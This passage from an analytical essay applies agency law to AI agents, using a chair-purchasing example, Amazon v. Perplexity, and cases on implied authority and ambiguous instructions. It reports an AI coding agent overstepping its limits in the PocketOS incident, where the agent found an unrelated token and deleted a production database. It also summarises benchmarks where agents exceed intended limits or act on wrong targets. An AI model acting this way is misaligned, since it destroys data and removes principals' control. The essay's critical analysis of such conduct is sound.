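A shop's server enforces only the shop's limits. It will reject an expired card, but it would ordinarily accept an order for 200 chairs from a firm that wanted 20. The firm has to enforce its own limits in a system it controls, and it has to design them carefully. If the payment system applies the $6,000 ceiling to each transaction rather than to the whole task, three orders of $2,500 will pass, even though they total $7,500.

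Code can reliably enforce limits on total spending, the number of orders, approved sellers and dates. It can also hold back a payment or a deletion until a person approves it. Limits that depend on meaning still need judgment, and so does value for money. Desai and Riedl cite a 2025 *Washington Post* column by Geoffrey Fowler about an AI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A $50 cap would have allowed that purchase, even though the eggs were overpriced.

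Some limits fall between the two. The chair grant requires approval for any contract that continues after delivery. Software can block a checkout page with a box marked "subscribe", but it may miss a renewal clause on the fourth page of the seller's terms. The firm could have the model read the terms and require approval whenever the model is unsure. That would help, but the limit would then be only as reliable as the model's reading.

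### A user can grant only what the user has

The firm cannot grant an agent rights that the firm itself lacks, however carefully it writes the grant. People can generally do through an agent whatever they could do themselves, but no more. Under § 201(a) of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, for example, even an express grant fails if another agreement governing the property prohibits the action. The same issue arises when a user sends an AI agent to a website whose owner doesn't want it there.

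Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is the leading example. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' accounts without identifying itself. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in the store.

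Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. Under the federal Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that threatened its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

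On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Jones Day explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which Facebook users had let another company use their accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. It compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can refuse that person entry even though the friend lent the key.

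The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August 2026. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the court that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the Assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and the user gained access with the Assistant's help. This reasoning had little to do with the user's power to give permission. Smith added that Amazon's reading of the Act could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

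The decision therefore leaves open whether an Amazon customer can authorize an AI agent to enter an account against Amazon's wishes. Smith limited the decision to the facts of the case and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) concludes that a product whose own servers contact the website might fare worse. It also concludes that website owners can still sue for breach of contract, trespass to chattels (interference with someone's movable property) or unfair competition. Its example is hiQ, which won an appeal against LinkedIn under the same federal Act. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

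Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. At a hearing in November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December 2026, she dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed Amazon to proceed with claims about the Assistant's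 use on iPhones and iPads, which it has yet to prove (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

The dispute also shows a weakness in Desai and Riedl's argument. A server can refuse AI agents only if it can recognize them, and Amazon said it could not tell Comet from a human shopper. Its employees spent many hours building tools to detect and block the browser. Amazon has since blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse. Constantin reports that people who sent Muse to the store in September 2026 saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaching terms they had accepted. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta said Muse could use those details without seeing them. An access token would avoid the argument about passwords, but only Amazon can issue one.

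An individual user cannot waive Amazon's terms on Amazon's behalf, but there are good reasons for a court or legislature to limit what a website's terms can forbid. A customer who can send an assistant to a shop might expect to send software too, and a dominant retailer could use its terms to keep out tools that find better prices elsewhere. Smith thought that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

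This is the reason to restrict the agent to buying the chairs from businesses that accept orders placed by software. If a seller's site shows the agent a notice like Amazon's, the agent should not disguise itself as a human shopper. It can buy from another seller, or tell the firm that the best chairs are on a site where an employee will have to place the order.

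## Working out what an instruction implies

An AI agent with a full written grant of authority has less to work out, but most users will send something closer to the original twelve-word chair order. The agent must then work out what else the firm has authorized. Under § 2.02(1) of the Restatement, an agent may take any action "designated or implied in the principal's manifestations" and any that is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on how the agent reasonably understands those manifestations and objectives when it decides how to act.

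A necessary act is one the task requires, and an incidental act is a lesser one that ordinarily goes with the task. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the example of someone who agrees to drive a package across the country. The driver may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, but may not sell a house along the way. Similarly, if an owner tells an auctioneer only to sell some painted figurines, the auctioneer may accept bids for them.

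The agent's understanding of the objective must also be reasonable, which under § 2.02(3) means that it fits what the principal said and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances in which the agency began. An agent that took the chair order as a request to improve the office could use that reading to justify buying lamps and plants, even though the firm asked only for chairs.

Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail, spend up to $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. One carrier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. Because the principal didn't name a carrier, the agent may choose, and can reasonably pay the $95 if the postal service has been unreliable lately.

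### Where implied authority comes from

The simplest source of implied authority is necessity. If every suitable seller requires customers to open an account, an agent told to buy chairs may open one. But an agent can't make a step necessary by choosing an option that requires it. If one seller charges a $300 membership fee and others sell equally good chairs without one, the task does not require the fee.

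Custom can make an act incidental even when the agent could manage without it. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) quotes a comment to § 2.02 that it is natural to assume a principal wants the agent to "proceed in the usual and ordinary way". If furniture sellers usually ask for a deposit, the agent may pay one. But custom can only fill in the details of an instruction the principal has given. The bicycle shop assistant in the earlier example had no authority to buy coffee on the strength of a magazine article, because the owner had not asked for coffee. An AI agent will also have learned customs from many trades and countries in training, most of which have no bearing on how this firm buys furniture.

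The same words can also give different authority to people in different jobs. In *Railway v. Hoover*, the Arkansas Supreme Court held that a railway surgeon employed to treat patients could not make the railway pay for a patient's board. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to a job is the role the deployer has given it. A system prompt that puts an agent in charge of office maintenance supports more implied authority over repairs than one that sets it up to compare prices.

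The last source is past dealings, including a principal's habit of approving departures from its instructions. Suppose the agent went about $100 over the limit on each of the firm's last three furniture orders to cover delivery, and the office manager replied "fine" each time. The agent could reasonably believe that the firm would accept another small overrun for delivery, but not one of $1,500. The pattern would mean little if the manager had never noticed the overruns, and the agent could no longer rely on it after a new instruction to stay within the limit.

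An AI agent that starts each task without memory can rely on past dealings only if someone gives it the records. Approvals by other customers of the same developer don't count, because they aren't evidence of what the firm it is working for wants.

### *Mill Street Church* and the painter's helper

The Kentucky Court of Appeals relied heavily on past dealings in *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* (1990). The church's elders hired a member, Bill Hogan, to paint the building. They decided among themselves that another member, Gary Petty, would help if necessary. On earlier jobs the church had let Hogan hire his brother Sam.

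Hogan worked alone until he reached the baptistry, which was high and difficult to paint. He discussed a helper with one of the elders, who mentioned Petty but said he was hard to reach. Nobody told Hogan he had to use Petty, so he hired his brother Sam. Half an hour into the job, a leg of Sam's ladder broke, and he fell and broke his arm. Sam's claim to workers' compensation from the church depended on whether Hogan had authority to hire him.

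The court held that he had implied authority to hire help. The church had let him hire his brother or others before, one person could not paint the whole interior, and nobody had told him that the elders had a different plan. The court treated similar past practice as one of the most important signs of implied authority.

The court defined implied authority as authority that the principal "actually intended" the agent to have, yet the elders had intended Petty to be the helper. The result makes better sense under § 2.02, where authority depends on what Hogan could reasonably understand. The court also thought it unfair to disappoint Sam, who had relied on his brother's word, but that concern is about protecting outsiders, not about actual authority.

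The case might have gone the other way without the past practice and the difficulty of the job. In *Pine Bluff Heading Company v. Bock* (1924), the Arkansas Supreme Court held that a man's job buying heading bolts (wood for making barrel ends) did not by itself authorize him to hire other buyers. An AI agent should likewise look for evidence about the particular task and principal before concluding that it may bring in help.

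### *Dye v. Tamko* and the "I agree" button

An agent that buys something usually has to accept the seller's terms. In *Dye v. Tamko Building Products, Inc.* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether roofers had accepted such terms for the homeowners who hired them. Tamko, which makes roofing shingles, printed its entire purchase agreement on the outside of every package. One clause required buyers to take disputes to arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial. The roofers ordered the shingles, opened the packages and installed them.

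The court held that the agreement bound the homeowners. The wrapper contained a valid offer, and opening the package and keeping the shingles was a reasonable way to accept it. The homeowners had expressly authorized the roofers to buy and install shingles, and that authority necessarily included accepting the terms of purchase. The court added that, in any case, the law would treat the homeowners as having notice of the terms because their roofers did.

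A year later, the Oklahoma Supreme Court reached the opposite result on wrappers from the same manufacturer. In *Williams v. TAMKO Building Products Inc* (2019), it held that an agent whose only authority is to select and install shingles can't waive the owner's constitutional rights, such as access to the courts. It also held that printing such a waiver on packaging that would be thrown away was unconscionable, or too unfair to enforce. TAMKO Building Products (2020) asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that state courts were inventing agency rules that disfavoured arbitration. The Court declined to hear the case, which left the disagreement between the state courts unresolved.

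*Dye* suggests that an AI agent with authority to buy chairs may click "I agree" on the seller's ordinary terms, and that the firm is bound by them even if no employee read them. This seems right as a general rule. Sellers rarely sell without terms, so an agent that couldn't accept any could buy very little. The Oklahoma court's worry about packaging has less force online, where the agent can save a copy of the terms for the firm. But the court's objection to waiving the right to sue would apply equally to terms accepted with a click.

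Even under *Dye*, the agent's authority should extend only to terms that belong to the purchase. Open Casebook gives the example of an agent who buys rare gaming books from a seller who bullied the principal at school. The contract the agent signs requires any claim about the bullying to go to arbitration. The agent had authority to sign a purchase agreement but not to give up the principal's unrelated claims. In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina, Inc.* (2018), a court held that a tax and estate planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form.

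The chair-buying agent should therefore leave optional boxes unticked and look for terms that cover more than the chairs, such as permission to use the firm's name in advertising. A roofer on a ladder might be excused for not reading a wrapper closely, but software can read several pages of terms in seconds.

### An ordered test

The Restatement does not set out implied authority as a series of steps, but an agent can apply the rules in this order:

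1. Check whether the principal has expressly required, permitted or forbidden the act. A clear answer settles the matter.
2. Identify the objective from the principal's words and the circumstances of the task.
3. Decide whether the act is necessary to that objective, or whether custom, the agent's position or past dealings make it an ordinary part of the task. If not, the agent has no authority to do it.
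4. Consider the cost of the act, whether anyone could undo it and what it would affect outside the task. The agent may go ahead only if a reasonable person with the same information would still believe that the principal wanted it done.

Suppose the best chairs cost $5,600 and the seller charges $240 for delivery. The agent may pay the fee because the firm asked for delivered chairs, buyers commonly pay such fees, and the total of $5,840 is below $6,000. If the fee took the total above $6,000, whether the agent could pay it would depend on unclear wording, which the next section covers.

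Whether the agent may dispose of the old chairs is a harder question. The original order alone does not give it authority to do so. "Replace" suggests that the old chairs will go out of use, and the seller may offer to take them away. But the firm can receive and use the new chairs without getting rid of the old ones, which it might want to sell, give to staff or keep as spares. Leaving them in a corridor for a week would be a nuisance, but the firm could not recover them once the seller had scrapped them. If the firm had sent its old furniture away with the delivery van on its last few orders, step 3 would favour disposal, and the low value of used office chairs would make step 4 easy to satisfy.

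The $1,500-a-year maintenance contract fails at step 3. Office chairs work without one, and a buyer would not ordinarily add one. The ceiling limits what the agent may spend on chairs and does not authorize it to buy other things with the remainder, even if the chairs cost $4,300 and the first year's fee would bring the total to only $5,800. A second year would bring it to $7,300. The answer might differ for a large photocopier, which businesses often buy with a service contract. A warranty included with the chairs at no extra charge is also different, because it is part of what the seller is selling.

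### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held its customers' live business records. The next day, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

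The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where programmers test changes away from the live system. It encountered a credential mismatch, a problem with login details, and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume, which contained the production database and its backups, in nine seconds.

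PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered the data. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane confirmed the recovery.

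The two companies disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that Railway had not made the choice obvious. The dispute affects who should be blamed, but not whether the agent had authority. On that question, both agree that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

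Under the first step of the test, therefore, the agent had no permission and may even have been forbidden to do what it did. In its later explanation, the agent quoted a rule against destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, so the rule did not literally cover a storage volume. A reasonable programmer would still have taken it as a sign that PocketOS did not want drastic acts it had not requested.

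At the second step, the objective was to finish a routine task in staging. The deletion clearly fails at the third step, because correcting login details does not require deleting stored data, and the agent could have reported the mismatch and stopped. The best argument for the agent is custom, since programmers sometimes wipe and rebuild a test environment. Crane does not describe any such practice at PocketOS, but if the company had let the agent do this before, deleting a volume that held only test data might have been an ordinary part of the work.

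Even with such a practice, this deletion would fail at the fourth step. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Software's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the other facts are enough. The agent made a deletion on a volume that held live data, and it had no way to undo the deletion through Railway's system. There was also no emergency, for which the law has separate rules.

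Using the token was a separate act that needed its own authority. PocketOS had created the token for managing domains. Even if the agent could not tell this from the file, not knowing the token's purpose gave it no reason to believe it may use the token. Railway's system accepted the token because it was valid, which established permission but not authority.

Section 2.02(1) covers acts incidental to the principal's objectives, but an act is not incidental merely because it helps achieve one of them. A buyer, for example, could not sell the firm's desks to pay for better chairs. The agent was trying to achieve one of PocketOS's objectives, but PocketOS also wanted to keep its data, and a reasonable agent would have known that without being told. Authority depends on what the agent could reasonably believe when it decided to act. Without some custom or past practice behind it, the deletion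 would therefore have been unauthorized even if the volume had held only test data and the deletion had fixed the mismatch. Railway's recovery of the data did not make the deletion authorized either.

Riedl and Desai thought it increasingly unlikely that an agent with a harmless goal would carry out a plan that overtly harmed its user, because developers train models to avoid harm. But they acknowledged that an agent might exceed its implied authority if it misunderstands the consequences of its actions, and the PocketOS deletion fits that description. One incident can't show how common such overreach is, but researchers have begun to measure it, and a later section covers their findings.

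A coding agent still does not need a specific request for every deletion. As an ordinary part of the job, programmers remove their own temporary files and shut down test programs they started, so an agent that creates a scratch file while fixing a bug may delete it afterwards.

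## Reading an ambiguous instruction

The instruction to buy chairs is unclear about whether the $6,000 limit includes delivery. With chairs at $5,900 and delivery at $250, the purchase is $100 under the limit if delivery is excluded and $150 over if it is included. The agent needs a way to choose between these readings.

The Restatement provides one in § 2.02(2), which Open Casebook reprints. It has two steps:

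1. If the agent knows what the principal means by the words, that meaning governs, even if nobody else would use the words that way.
2. If the agent knows of no such meaning, it must read the words as "a reasonable person in the agent's position" would read them in context. The context includes circumstances of which the agent has notice and the agent's fiduciary duty to the principal.

Notice covers facts that the agent knows, has reason to know, or has been properly told. The reference to fiduciary duty matters because people who must act for someone else's benefit read an order differently from people looking for the easiest way to satisfy it.

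Section 2.02(3), which the last section used to work out implied tasks, applies a similar test to the principal's objectives. The two rules work together when the words alone don't settle what the agent should do. Suppose the firm's current chairs are out of production. If "replace" means "buy the same model again", nobody can carry out the order. But the firm evidently wants its staff to have somewhere to sit, so a reasonable agent would buy similar chairs. The answer would change if the agent knew that the new chairs had to match twenty others that the firm was keeping.

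### Horses and cobras

DeMott's 2014 chapter on how agents should interpret instructions uses the example "Buy no more horses". Suppose the owner of a riding stable gives an agent this order and the agent then buys a pony. Many riders distinguish ponies from horses by height, so the agent could claim to have obeyed. But if the agent knows that the owner calls every animal in the stable a horse, the owner's usage settles the question at the first step. The agent must follow a private meaning that it knows about, though it cannot follow one that the owner has never revealed.

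If the agent knows of no special usage, it has to consider why a stable owner would say this. The owner is probably short of money, feed or stalls, and a pony needs all of them. A reasonable agent would leave the pony alone. Literal compliance is no defence, because the words are only evidence of what the owner wants.

The stable owner almost certainly did not mean to forbid buying a rocking horse for the waiting room, though the agent would need authority from somewhere else to buy one. In a toy shop with forty unsold rocking horses, the same four words would forbid buying another.

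In DeMott's other example, a principal gives an agent $100,000 to spend on animals "as you see fit", and the agent spends part of it on cobras. The phrase lets the agent choose among purchases that serve the principal's purpose, so the agent still has to work out what that purpose is, even though cobras fit the literal words. If the principal runs a reptile house, cobras may be a sensible choice, and the principal can't complain merely because pythons would have been preferable. If the principal runs a children's petting farm, no reasonable agent would think the phrase covered venomous snakes.

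Users often give AI agents similar freedom by adding "use your best judgment". If the chair order included those words, the agent could choose a colour, even if the office manager turned out to dislike it. The agent's belief that kneeling stools are better for people's backs would still not allow it to buy twenty of them.

### How an instruction differs from a contract

A court interpreting a contract looks for what both parties agreed, and each party may look after its own interests. If a seller has promised delivery "to the building", and the trade understands this to mean the front door, the seller may leave the chairs there even if it knows the firm would like them carried upstairs. The firm's own agent can't ignore that preference when it arranges the delivery, because its job is to get what the firm wants.

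The difference is clearest when two people innocently mean different things. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), a buyer and a seller agreed on a cargo of cotton to arrive from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships of that name left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyer meant the October ship, but the seller offered cotton from the December one. An English court refused to make the buyer pay, and lawyers usually explain the result by saying that the parties never reached an agreement.

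An instruction does not require such agreement about its meaning. If a principal had told an agent to buy the *Peerless* cotton, and the agent honestly and reasonably bought the wrong cargo, the agent would have been bargaining on the principal's behalf, and one of them would still have to bear the loss.

### *Ireland v Livingston* and the cost of ambiguity

The leading case on who bears the risk of an ambiguous instruction is the House of Lords' *Ireland v. Livingston*, from April 1872. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, ordered 500 tons of sugar within a price limit from commission agents in Mauritius, who bought goods for overseas customers for a fee. He wrote that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. The agents could buy only about 400 tons at his price, and they sent it in one vessel.

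Livingston refused the sugar. He read his letter as an order for a single cargo of at least 450 tons. The agents had read it as an order for about 500 tons that they could send in more than one shipment, so they considered the 400 tons a first instalment. The lower courts had disagreed about the letter, which suggests that it was unclear. The House of Lords decided for the agents because the letter could be read their way and they had acted on it in good faith. Livingston therefore had to accept the sugar, even if he had meant something else.

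Courts elsewhere took the same approach, including one in Ceylon in *Majeed v. Weiss et al*. In the North Carolina case *Talge Mahogany Co. v. Yeager Manufacturing Co*, a company had authorized someone "to sit in and plug for us" at a creditors' meeting. The court called the phrase ambiguous and upheld the jury's decision to accept the defendant's good-faith reading of it. It quoted Joseph Story, who wrote in a treatise that "the principal will be bound, and the agent will be exonerated".

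The principal therefore bears the loss from an ambiguous order if the agent acted in good faith, did not know what the principal meant, and chose a reasonable reading. This is fair because the principal chose the words and could usually have made them clearer with little effort. The same reasoning does not apply to words the agent chose. In *Kinnear v. Powell*, an 1893 New York case, the plaintiff claimed $2,655 because a charter, the contract for hiring a ship, did not set a lower freight rate for 25,000 cases bound for Calcutta. The court said the defendants would not have been liable for the ambiguity if the disputed phrase had come from the plaintiff's own letters of instruction.

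The same distinction would be useful with AI agents, which often restate a request as a plan before they start. If the firm writes "up to $6,000" and the agent restates this in its plan as "chair budget: $6,000, shipping separate", the agent introduced the misreading. The firm should not lose its complaint merely because the agent then followed its own plan.

In the original order, the better reading is that $6,000 covers everything. The firm asked for delivered chairs, and people who set a spending limit usually care about the total they spend. The agent's duty to the firm also supports this reading. If another seller offers suitable chairs for $5,700 including delivery, buying them satisfies both readings, while the $6,150 purchase satisfies only one. But the chairs-only reading is not absurd. If the agent adopted it because the firm's past orders listed freight under a separate budget,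 the agent would have a good claim to protection, and the firm would have to pay the extra $150. Without such evidence, the claim would be much weaker. Later English judges have said that an agent who can see the ambiguity may have to ask about it, as the next section discusses.

### What counts as context for an AI agent

An instruction that looks ambiguous on its own may be clear in context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified only when its wording and the available context together don't determine what the agent should do. For example, a new employee told to "order the usual paper" may not know which paper to buy until they see last year's invoices.

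Earlier messages are the best evidence of what a particular principal means. If the office manager wrote in March that "our budgets never include freight", an agent with that message in its saved memory knows that "up to $6,000" excludes freight, and the first step of the rule resolves the ambiguity. A new instruction can override an old message, and the principal's wishes can change even without a new instruction, as a later section explains.

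Files are harder, because an AI agent may have access to thousands that it has never opened. Under the idea of notice, if the order mentions a floor plan, the agent has reason to know what the plan shows and should open it. It doesn't have to search every folder for remarks about furniture. A fair test is whether a careful employee with the same access would have looked there before spending $6,000. The test should assume that the employee can search as quickly as software can.

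Defaults count as evidence only if they reveal something about what the principal meant. Suppose the system prompt contains the line "Treat every budget as including tax and delivery unless told otherwise." If the firm wrote or approved that line, it works like a house rule. If the company that rents out the agent wrote it and the firm never saw it, it is weak evidence of what the firm meant. A seller's default, such as a checkout page that preselects express delivery, is no evidence.

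The model's training can show how English speakers generally use "budget" or "replace", which is relevant to the second step, but not how this firm uses them.

### Experiments with unclear instructions

Several research groups have tested what AI agents do when an instruction leaves something out. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model, GPT-4o, shorten the descriptions of 500 well-described software problems, leaving out much of the detail. Six models then tried to fix the problems in three settings: with the full description, with only the short one, and with the short one plus a simulated user who could supply the missing facts. Given only the short description and no prompt about asking questions, the models went ahead without asking. Making them consult the simulated user raised performance by up to 74% over the short description alone.

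The models filled the gaps differently. In legal terms, Claude Sonnet 4 looked for context, exploring the code at length and trying several solutions, while Qwen 3 Coder relied on general knowledge. Some of Qwen 3 Coder's assumptions were right, but a model may have seen public code in training, so correct assumptions about it are weak evidence that the model would judge a private firm's purchasing habits correctly.

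In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from longer tasks to produce 285 variants, then ran agents on each variant to see whether the missing information mattered. On 100 variants of tasks involving many software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% at least once in three attempts, compared with 100% of the originals. Some of that drop may be due to selection, because the researchers kept only tasks that the model had already solved.

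Performance depended heavily on what kind of information was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 still solved 91.7% of the variants that lacked background knowledge, such as who "the team" was, but only 36.7% of those that lacked a constraint, such as a threshold or a date range. The first figure seems to rest on only about a dozen tasks, but the pattern is plausible. An agent can often find out who is on a team, while there may be nothing in the files to show that the user wanted customers aged 18 to 34.

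Pu and colleagues also noticed that vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out. When they replaced a file's name with "the file", agents often made confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a detail that was missing entirely was sometimes easier to notice.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compared vague information with missing information. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks: one complete, and six with a vague or missing goal, context or constraint. They tested five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that pass information to a model and run its tools. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

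| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Vague constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The figures for goals understate how well the agents did, because agents that stopped to ask a question received no reply, and a run could count as unfinished even if stopping was sensible. Huang and colleagues estimated that with full answers, success would have risen to 36.6% for missing goals and 31.6% for vague ones. These estimates reverse the order in the table and agree with what Pu and colleagues saw.

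The evaluators judged the runs in the last row by limits that nobody had told the agents about, so the zero there does not show that the agents misread anything. Under § 2.02, an undisclosed limit restricts an agent only if a reasonable person would have inferred it. Most people would infer that they should not open a colleague's password file, but not that one of two available databases was off limits.

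When the constraints were vague, the agents finished nearly as many tasks as before but kept within the intended limits less than half the time. Some of these runs might still satisfy the House of Lords. In one scheduling task, the vague version forbade clearly secret material but described certain profile tools as resources for submitting the work. An agent that used those tools had some basis for thinking it was allowed to. The benchmark measures how often agents departed from what the task's author intended, so it counts some departures that the law would excuse as reasonable.

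It would excuse fewer of the mistakes that Ji, Zhang and colleagues found in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026). They built 69 kinds of task from software operations, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Each task had one correct action. Only the wording of the request changed, varying in how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They gave the resulting 2,208 prompts to five combinations of model and coding tool, with no human approving each step.

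When a request named its target exactly, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest targets, such as "the old one" where several objects matched, that rate was 8.6%, and agents touched a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted. Unclear wording about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the same rate from 50.9% to 29.4%. Overall, agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

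*Ireland v Livingston* would not protect most of these guesses. The commission agents could point to words in Livingston's letter that supported their reading, but an AI agent that sees three old branches and deletes one has no reason for choosing it over the other two, so it has not interpreted the instruction.

The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have reached a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have been contained (65.5%). A reasonable person would treat the danger as part of the context and want better evidence before deleting something on a live system. Two of the three models were small and cheaper, and Ji and colleagues allow that a few tasks may have had other defensible answers. But neither point explains why the same agents were hardly more careful when a mistake could do more damage.

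### A reasonable person or a reasonable system

The Restatement refers to a reasonable person, and an AI agent isn't one. A reviewer could instead ask how a reasonable AI system would have read the order. This standard has some appeal because it could allow for the ways an AI agent differs from a person. The agent reads much faster, but it hasn't overheard the office manager complaining about last year's overspending, and it can't see that half the staff use standing desks.

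But "reasonable system" could easily come to mean "typical system". If most agents guessed which branch the user meant, guessing would count as reasonable, and so would any other flaw that every model shared. Users would also have to learn how each new model tends to misread them. Most people write to an AI agent in ordinary language and expect it to understand them roughly as a competent colleague would.

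The existing rule already fits software agents, because it describes a reasonable person *in the agent's position*. A competent buyer with the software's records and reading speed would not know about the standing desks unless a record mentioned them, but would have noticed the delivery charge on the seller's second page.

### Whether inferring intent gives the agent too much freedom

Some people would rather have an agent that follows its instructions literally. An agent allowed to go beyond the wording can claim that the principal "really" wanted whatever it chose to do. For example, it might buy $6,400 chairs and argue that the firm must care about its employees' backs. A literal agent is easier to predict, and its owner can check its work against the text.

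Section 2.02 makes the principal's wishes the standard, and the agent's opinion about what would be good for the firm is not evidence of what the firm wants. Nothing in the firm's words or conduct suggests that it would pay more than $6,000 for better back support, so the agent can't infer that it would. An agent that knows what the firm meant and does something else is departing from the instruction, not resolving an ambiguity. That departure needs a separate justification, which a later section examines.

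An agent that reads its instructions literally still uses judgment. The agent that spent the petting farm's money on cobras followed the literal words but made a terrible choice. In both of DeMott's examples, considering the principal's purpose left the agent with less freedom than the words alone would have.

The reply is weaker in practice, because an AI agent can produce a plausible account of the firm's wishes for almost any purchase, and that account may reflect what most customers want rather than what this firm wants. A firm can make such accounts easier to test by having the agent record, before it acts, how it read any unclear words and which message or file supports that reading. For the delivery charge, the agent might cite last year's three furniture orders, each with freight under a separate budget. If it cites only the quality of the chairs, it has given a reason for the purchase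 but no evidence that the firm authorized it.

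## When the agent should ask first

If the firm's records don't show what an order means, the agent can ask the firm. But every question takes up someone's time, and an agent that asked about everything would save little work. Kolt gives the example of a user who wants $1 million from a retail platform, and asks whether the agent has to seek the user's consent from time to time and, if so, how often.

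Agency law sets no rule for how often an agent should check with its principal, but English judges have said that an agent should check before acting when it can see that an instruction is ambiguous, or when it has good reason to doubt that the principal authorized the instruction. The leading cases involve banks, because a bank acts as its customer's agent when it makes a payment on the customer's orders.

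### Ambiguity the agent can see

*Ireland v Livingston* protects an agent who honestly and reasonably misreads an unclear order. The English Court of Appeal narrowed that protection in *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank (No 2)*. According to Lloyd's Law Reports' *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Indian buyers bought cloves from sellers in Singapore, then heard that the ship and its cargo were lost. They persuaded an Indian court to stop Punjab and Sind Bank from paying under its letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay when someone presents the right documents). European Asian Bank had already paid out the discounted value of the letter, so it sued for the money in England.

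Lord Justice Robert Goff accepted that agents usually expect to act on their instructions without further inquiry. But where an ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document", he thought it "may well be right" for the agent to ask the principal to clear it up first, if there is time. He added that modern communications strengthened the case for asking.

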